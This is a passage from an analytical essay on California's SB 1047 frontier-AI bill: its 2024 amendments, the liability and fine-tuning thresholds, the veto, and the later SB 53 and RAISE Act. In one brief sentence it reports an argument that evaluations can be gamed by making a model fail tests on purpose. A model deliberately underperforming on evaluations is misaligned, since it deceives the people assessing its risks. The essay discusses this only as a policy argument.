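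The 3 July text added another exclusion, for cases where someone joined a covered model to a different program or model and the combination did harm. The harm did not count if the covered model "did not materially contribute" to making the other component dangerous. This closely matches Charles Foster's example, in which one developer releases a safe model, another releases an unsafe one, and a third party combines them. The first developer could then argue that its model had not materially contributed. A court would have had to decide what "materially" meant, and a general model that helped a little with every step of an attack would have been a difficult case.

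The July text also changed two of the listed harms. Damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure now counted only if a model had provided "precise instructions" for them, which weakened Quintin Pope's argument that criminals' ordinary use of a popular model would soon add up to $500 million in damage. For damage by a model acting on its own, the 20 June text had required conduct that would be a serious or violent felony if a human had done it. The July text widened this to any crime involving intent, recklessness or gross negligence, but also required the model to have acted with limited human oversight.

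Context Fund, a group from the open-source AI community that opposed the bill, concludes in its *Analysis of the 7/3 Revision of SB 1047* that the 3 July text introduced the $100 million threshold and did little else. The threshold had been in the bill since 5 June. The July revision did reduce a developer's responsibility for combined software and for cyberattacks, changes that Context Fund's summary omits.

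### Responsibility for other people's misuse

The rewrites did not win over the main opponents, whose campaign grew in June and July. The startup investor Y Combinator, more than 140 startups, Andrew Ng and the AI Alliance, a coalition that promotes open AI development, argued that the bill would still hurt startups and open-weight models. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz registered its opposition at the Judiciary Committee's hearing (CalMatters, *Assembly Standing Committee on Judiciary*, 2024). By then, Wiener had circulated a six-page letter replying to critics.

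At that hearing, Laura Bennett of CalChamber compared the bill to making engine designers certify that nobody could use their engine to build a dangerous car, then holding them automatically liable if somebody did. Wiener answered that the bill required no guarantee and did not impose strict liability, under which a developer would have to pay for harm even if it had acted reasonably. He added that car and plane makers must design for safety, regardless of what the driver or pilot later does.

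Wiener was right about the standard, since the text asked for reasonable safeguards and prohibited release only if an unreasonable risk remained. Bennett's comparison was stronger on a point she did not spell out, which is that an engine maker does not usually have to plan for customers who rebuild the engine, whereas a covered developer had to consider what its model could do after others had fine-tuned it. Mowshowitz answered that a danger which a cheap fine-tune can bring out was mostly there already. His answer is persuasive for stripped safeguards but less so for large amounts of new specialist training.

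Wiener also stressed that anyone harmed by a model could already sue its developer under ordinary tort law, whereas only the Attorney General could sue for a breach of the bill's safety duties. At the June hearing Patterson asked him whether the bill would stop those tort suits, which it would not. The bill's liability was narrower than existing tort liability, but it added to it. Wiener overstated the bill's protections when he told the committee that a developer who had done the evaluation was protected, because a company that tested its model, found an unreasonable risk and released it anyway would have broken the law.

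Some of the opponents' complaints no longer matched the bill. Since 20 June, the duty to build in a full shutdown had covered only training and copies of a model that the developer controlled, but Bennett objected to it without that limit. Daylami accepted that the scope was clearer but raised the narrower objection that a developer might have to be able to shut down harmless uses along with dangerous ones. The developer had to certify only that it had complied with the law, though Bennett described the certification as a promise that a model "will not lead to certain outcomes".

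### What startups stood to lose

In a letter that the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quoted, the Chamber of Progress claimed that the bill favoured the largest existing models and their derivatives, which would leave fewer new models made from scratch. The bill did impose its full duties on a company that trained its own covered model and none on a company that adapted a large firm's covered model with less than 3 × 10^25 FLOP. But a newcomer could train from scratch without any duties if it stayed below either the compute or the cost threshold, and the large firm was responsible for the derivatives that supposedly gave it an advantage. The disadvantage would have been limited to newcomers able to spend more than $100 million on one model.

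At the June hearing, a scientist from a San Diego weather-forecasting company raised a concern closer to that of most startups. The scientist said that the company's own model would not be covered, but that small firms adapt models from big ones and cannot build a business if someone else's misuse might get the underlying model shut down. Bauer-Kahan replied that developers only needed to be able to shut down models they controlled. This was a good answer for startups that had downloaded an open-weight model, because the developer had no duty to shut down their copies, but startups that used a closed model over the internet could still lose access.

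The cost floor and the shutdown amendment left open whether large firms would keep publishing their models' weights. Before releasing a covered model, a developer had to take reasonable precautions against critical harm from every derivative below the fine-tuning threshold, including copies it would no longer control. Ion Stoica, a Berkeley computer scientist and co-founder of the software company Databricks, predicted at the July hearing that if the bill passed, everyone would be using foreign open models within a year, probably Chinese ones. In his group's rankings, three of the six best open models were already Chinese.

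Wiener replied that Meta, the largest developer of open models he knew of, had publicly committed to the same kind of testing. But breaking a voluntary commitment carries no penalty, so Meta's was weak evidence of what it would release once the Attorney General could sue. Stoica's forecast was also stronger than the bill's text supports. Startups could have kept using every open model published by mid-2024, because none was large enough to be covered. They could have lost future models above both thresholds if the developers could not show that modified copies would be reasonably safe. Supporters of the bill wanted developers to withhold the dangerous ones. Startups would have lost out when a cautious company withheld harmless models too, and nobody at the hearings could estimate how many there would be.

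Stoica also objected that the bill tried to make models safe by limiting their cost and computing power, even though safer cars and planes cost more to build. The bill set no such limit; it only imposed duties on developers whose models passed the thresholds. He also proposed funding research into better tests, publishing them, and relying on public and commercial pressure until the risks were clearer. Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, answered that companies had disbanded safety teams when it suited them and that voluntary commitments were not reliable enough.

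The Judiciary Committee approved the bill 9 to 1 and sent it to Appropriations. Before the vote, Patterson asked whether Governor Newsom would support it. "I speak for Scott Wiener, not Gavin Newsom," Wiener said. He reminded the committee that the Legislature had not overridden a governor's veto in almost half a century.

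## The August amendments, the veto and the thresholds in later laws

On 23 July, before the Assembly Appropriations Committee voted on SB 1047, Anthropic (2024) wrote to the committee's chair, Buffy Wicks, that it did not support the current text but would support the bill if it included all the changes Anthropic proposed. Under its plan, a developer that spent more than $100 million training a model would have to write and publish a safety protocol, but the state would not prescribe the contents. Before any harm occurred, the state could act only to stop an imminent catastrophe or if a developer had no protocol, ignored its protocol or lied about it. After a catastrophe, a court would weigh the quality of the protocol when deciding whether the developer had taken reasonable care.

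Anthropic wanted developers to keep some responsibility for what other people did with their models. It accepted that courts would not blame a laptop manufacturer for a terrorist attack planned on its laptop, because the manufacturer could not have prevented the attack. But it argued that developers can in principle train an AI model to refuse to help, so they should investigate catastrophic misuse and take reasonable steps against it. The argument fits closed models better than open-weight ones, because users can fine-tune open-weight models to stop refusing.

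Anthropic also wanted to set the fine-tuning threshold in dollars. Responsibility would pass to the fine-tuner once it spent $10 million or 10 percent of the cost of the original model, whichever was greater. If a model cost $1 billion to train, its developer would have remained responsible until someone else spent $100 million fine-tuning it.

### The compromise of 15 August

The Appropriations Committee passed an amended bill on 15 August by 11 votes to 3, according to the bill tracker FastDemocracy, and the Assembly amended the text on 19 and 22 August. Nathan Calvin worked for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors. The main changes listed by Calvin, in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, were these:

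- Developers had to take "reasonable care" to prevent critical harms, where the earlier text had demanded "reasonable assurance".
- A harm counted only if the developer had caused or "materially enabled" it by creating, storing, using or releasing the model.
- The Attorney General could seek civil penalties from developers for breaking the safety rules only if the violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety.
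- The Frontier Model Division disappeared. The existing Government Operations Agency took over the power to change the compute thresholds, under a board enlarged from five members to nine.
- Developers no longer certified their compliance under penalty of perjury, but they had to publish their protocols and audit reports, with redactions.
- Nobody became a developer by fine-tuning a covered model with less than $10 million of compute.

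Reasonable care is the ordinary standard in negligence cases. The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) listed what a court should consider in applying that standard, including the quality of the developer's protocol, whether the developer had followed it, and how it compared with the protocols of companies with similarly powerful models.

The new wording on causation did more for open-weight developers than the $10 million floor did. In Calvin's example, a criminal makes a safe covered model dangerous but could just as easily have built a dangerous model from scratch, so the original developer has not materially enabled the harm. The unsigned *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* explains that judges would often ask whether the criminal could have caused the harm anyway. This test partly addressed the Assembly privacy committee staff's doubt that a developer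 could keep its model safe after extensive fine-tuning by others. A developer would not be liable for expertise that someone else had added if the same training would have worked on any other model, but it could still be liable if its model supplied something the criminal could not get elsewhere.

The change to penalties weakened the bill more. A developer that released a covered model without testing it would have faced no fine unless harm followed or was imminent, though the Attorney General could still ask a court to order it to comply. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus still supported the bill, but complained that companies might gamble on nothing going wrong and let lawyers deal with the consequences. Mowshowitz, who collected this and other responses in *AI #78*, accepted that the bill would now do less good, but thought it had a better ratio of benefits to costs and was more likely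 to become law.

### When the $10 million floor mattered

The $10 million floor made no difference at 2024 prices, because the 3 × 10^25 FLOP at which a fine-tuner became responsible already cost at least $21 million. The floor would matter once 10^26 FLOP cost less than about $33 million, or if the state lowered the FLOP threshold.

Critics had warned that the bill could cover companies that spent far less than $100 million, since a threshold of 10^24 FLOP would have included some that spent as little as $700,000. The $100 million floor would have exempted these companies, and only a new law could have changed this.

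Falling prices would also have extended the original developer's responsibility. Suppose a company trains a model with 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP when that compute costs $105 million, and the price of 10^26 FLOP later falls to $10 million. Another company could then fine-tune the model with 10^26 FLOP, two-thirds of the original amount, before passing the $10 million floor. Mowshowitz considered a similar case, in which the state set the FLOP threshold for fine-tuning far too high. He thought it would matter little, because a court would see that the original developer had not materially enabled what the final model did.

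### The gap in the definition of a derivative

All this assumes that the original developer was responsible for copies fine-tuned below the threshold. The final text did not quite provide for that. It defined a fine-tuned derivative as a copy fine-tuned with computing power "not exceeding" 3 × 10^25 FLOP, "the cost of which" exceeded $10 million. Read literally, the definition combined a maximum amount of compute with a minimum cost:

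| Compute used for fine-tuning | Cost of $10 million or less | Cost above $10 million |
|---|---|---|
| Below 3 × 10^25 FLOP | Neither | Derivative of the original |
| Above 3 × 10^25 FLOP | Neither | New covered model |

At a price of $70 million for 10^26 FLOP, a copy fine-tuned with 2 × 10^25 FLOP ($14 million) would have counted as a derivative, but one fine-tuned with 10^25 FLOP ($7 million) would not. Nor would a copy whose safeguards someone had removed for a few hundred dollars. Once that price fell below $33 million, no fine-tuned copy could have met both conditions.

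The drafters almost certainly did not intend this gap. The June definition, as the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described it, had only the FLOP limit, which covered every smaller fine-tune. In August the drafters added the same cost clause to two definitions. It worked in the definition of a new covered model, where both numbers were minimums, but not in the definition of a derivative. Three guides to the bill do not mention the gap. The *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* describes a derivative as a copy or modified version of a covered model, and Mowshowitz told readers that fine-tunes costing less than $10 million remained the original developer's responsibility. Inside Global Tech, a blog by the law firm Covington, made a different mistake by describing derivatives as models fine-tuned with at least 3 × 10^25 FLOP, although the bill set that figure as the maximum.

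Several duties applied to derivatives by name, including the duty to take reasonable care over safeguards to prevent them from causing critical harms. A defendant would have had a textual argument that these duties did not cover the cheapest and most common modifications, but a developer could not safely have relied on it. The protocol still had to describe how the developer tested for the risks of later modification, which the bill defined to include fine-tuning and the removal of safeguards. The original covered model could also have "materially enabled" a harm done with a cheap modified copy, whether or not the copy was a derivative.

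### Who changed their minds

The amendments changed some critics' minds. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, had worried that a fixed FLOP threshold would eventually cover everything and that the shutdown duty could in effect ban open models. He said later versions had resolved both concerns and the $10 million floor helped further. Buterin was reassured that the dollar threshold would keep cheaper models out as computing prices fell, a feature Mowshowitz had criticised in June. Samuel Hammond, an economist who had thought the bill went too far, now called it very reasonable. Charles Foster, who had raised the case of the combined models, no longer considered it a bad bill.

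Dean Ball still opposed the bill. He thought "reasonable care" was too vague and that the law could discourage open releases because open models are harder to secure. Mowshowitz replied that the standard already required courts to balance costs against benefits, and that a developer would have to withhold a model only if releasing it was negligent. This would not fully reassure a company deciding whether to publish weights, because courts had no experience applying reasonable care to a model that anyone could alter.

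By Mowshowitz's count, Anthropic fully obtained three of its six major requests and mostly obtained two. The legislature refused to drop the rule that operators of large computing clusters must identify their customers. Anthropic got the $10 million fine-tuning threshold but not the 10 percent alternative. Anthropic (2024) told Newsom on 21 August that the new text was about halfway between the original bill and its own proposal, and that the bill's benefits now "likely outweigh its costs", though it was not certain. Elon Musk said California should probably pass the bill. OpenAI opposed it and argued that the federal government should regulate frontier models.

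Eight Democratic members of Congress from California had urged Newsom to oppose the bill in a letter of 15 August, before the committee voted. Two of them, Zoe Lofgren and Anna Eshoo, wrote again after the amendments, this time to the Assembly's speaker. Lofgren and Eshoo (2024) welcomed the public reporting and whistleblower protections but said the science of testing models was too undeveloped to support such a law. They preferred federal controls on the physical materials and equipment needed to make weapons. They also argued that a model released in another state would reach California over the internet anyway.

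That last argument was weaker than it looked, because most of the leading American developers were in California or sold their services there. The two representatives had a better point about the state of testing, although the amended bill let each developer choose its own tests. They also reversed the usual complaint about small companies by objecting that only a few large firms would have to comply. They feared that those firms would gain influence over the regulator, and they wanted lawmakers to find ways for small firms to meet the same requirements. The cost floor could not satisfy that objection, since its purpose was to exempt small firms.

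Lofgren also called the thresholds arbitrary and unscientific. Mowshowitz compared them to a 55 mph speed limit, which nobody can derive from science either. He blamed some of the opposition on confusion, citing one person's informal survey in which only about a quarter of respondents were confident that the state could not lower the $100 million threshold.

Business groups also remained opposed. The R Street Institute's *Coalition Urges Governor Newsom To Consider Vetoing SB 1047* (2024) acknowledged that supporters had made several amendments in good faith, but objected that the bill still regulated the development of models. Context Fund was among the groups that signed the coalition's letter, according to the Chamber of Progress' *Tech Coalition Urges Newsom to Veto AI Bill* (2024).

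### The veto

The Assembly passed the bill 48 to 16 on 28 August, and the Senate agreed to the amended version 30 to 9 the next day. Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. Roll Call's *Members of Congress pushed back on California's AI bill* (2024) named Google, the open-source organisation Mozilla and the eight Democrats among those who had urged a veto.

The governor's main objection was to how the bill selected models. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) argued that covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous or more so. He also complained that the bill did not account for whether a model was used in a high-risk setting, for critical decisions or with sensitive data, and so applied strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large system. He agreed that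 California should not wait for a catastrophe before acting, but wanted rules based on evidence about how AI systems and their abilities were developing.

The first objection was right about a real weakness, which the cost floor had made worse. But it was a reason to cover more models, and many of those asking for a veto wanted the state to cover fewer or none. The second objection does not fit how the harms in the bill would happen. Someone who asks a general chatbot for help with a biological weapon is not using it in a high-risk setting or giving it sensitive data, so a law based only on the setting would not cover that case.

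Mowshowitz had responded to the case against size and cost a month earlier in his *Guide to SB 1047*. He argued that the bill used compute only to decide which developers had to test their models for dangerous abilities. A developer that found none could go ahead with little trouble. He thought selecting models by their scores on particular tests would be worse, because a developer could easily make a model fail on purpose. His argument gives a reason to test a large model even if its customers use it for simple tasks, but it does not address small models that turn out to be dangerous, which the bill would never have required anyone to test.

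Wiener replied that the veto message criticised the bill both for going too far and for not going far enough. Lofgren praised the veto in the House Science Committee Democrats' *Ranking Member Lofgren Commends Governor Newsom for Veto* (2024) and repeated that Congress should handle the issue. MacKenzie's *ARI Urges California Members to Lead on AI Following SB 1047 Veto* reports that the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation asked the members of Congress who had sought the veto to pass national versions of the provisions they had said they liked, such as whistleblower protection.

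### Revenue in place of training cost

After the veto, Newsom convened a group of experts to propose a framework for frontier models, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). Wiener's next bill, SB 53, kept the threshold of 10^26 FLOP but removed the criterion based on the cost of the compute. In July 2025 the committee added an annual revenue threshold of $100 million to the definition of a large developer, to spare smaller startups. By September the figure had risen to $500 million. Newsom signed the bill on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after vetoing SB 1047.

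Under SB 53, any developer of a model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP must publish a report when it releases the model and tell the state about serious safety incidents. Only those with revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The law does not require developers to withhold dangerous models, and unlike SB 1047, it does not make them responsible for derivatives of their models.

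SB 1047's cost floor would have raised the compute threshold as computing prices fell. SB 53's threshold stays at 10^26 FLOP, so more developers will cross it over time, but those below its revenue threshold will have only the lighter duties. Revenue is easier to check than the market value of a training run, but it is a poorer guide to danger. A well-funded laboratory with no products could train the most powerful model in the world without being required to have a risk framework.

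New York's legislature stayed closer to the 2024 definition at first. The RAISE Act, as it passed in June 2025, covered models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP at a compute cost above $100 million. It also covered models distilled from a frontier model, meaning trained on its outputs, if they cost more than $5 million in compute. The duties applied only to developers that had spent more than $100 million in total on training frontier models. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after agreeing with lawmakers on amendments that brought it close to SB 53 and replaced the spending test with a $500 million revenue threshold.

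### Which models the 2024 definition would cover

Whether SB 1047 covered a model in 2026 would depend on how much compute was used to train it and what that compute was worth. The cost of 10^26 FLOP is less certain than Clark's $70 million estimate suggests, because he assumed that chips would do more work per hour than some developers have achieved. Meta reported using 30.8 million H100-hours and 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP to train Llama 3.1 405B, the open-weight model it released in July 2024. At that rate, 10^26 FLOP would take 81 million hours, compared with Clark's 35 million, and cost $162 million at $2 an hour.

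The $100 million floor would therefore begin to raise the compute threshold when an H100-hour cost less than $2.88 on Clark's assumptions, or less than $1.23 at Meta's rate. The $10 million floor on fine-tuning would do the same below 96 cents and 41 cents, respectively. Mowshowitz had presumed that the $10 million floor would take effect by January 2027. Even on Clark's assumptions, the price would have had to fall from $2 to less than 96 cents by then, or newer chips would have had to do twice as much work for the same money.

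The exact price makes little difference for the models whose compute is roughly known. At $1 an hour, the effective threshold would be between 1.2 and 2.9 × 10^26 FLOP. The research group Epoch AI estimated that xAI used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP to train Grok 4, released in July 2025. At that price, the compute would be worth at least $174 million, so the bill would have covered the model.

SB 1047 would not have covered the cheap open-weight models from China, which fell far below its thresholds. DeepSeek reported using 2.8 million chip-hours, which it valued at $5.6 million, for DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024. The model's size and training data imply about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, a thirtieth of the compute threshold. The same calculation gives an estimate of about 3 × 10^24 FLOP for Moonshot's Kimi K2, released in July 2025. Since neither would have been a covered model, versions that other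 people fine-tuned would not have been covered as derivatives either.

The Senate's performance test might have covered such models, but no known model exceeded 10^26 FLOP in mid-2024, so a developer would have had little to compare its own with. SB 53 doesn't cover them either, because it uses the same 10^26 FLOP threshold. New York's original distillation rule would have covered a cheap model only if its developer had trained it on a frontier model's outputs and had also spent more than $100 million on training frontier models.
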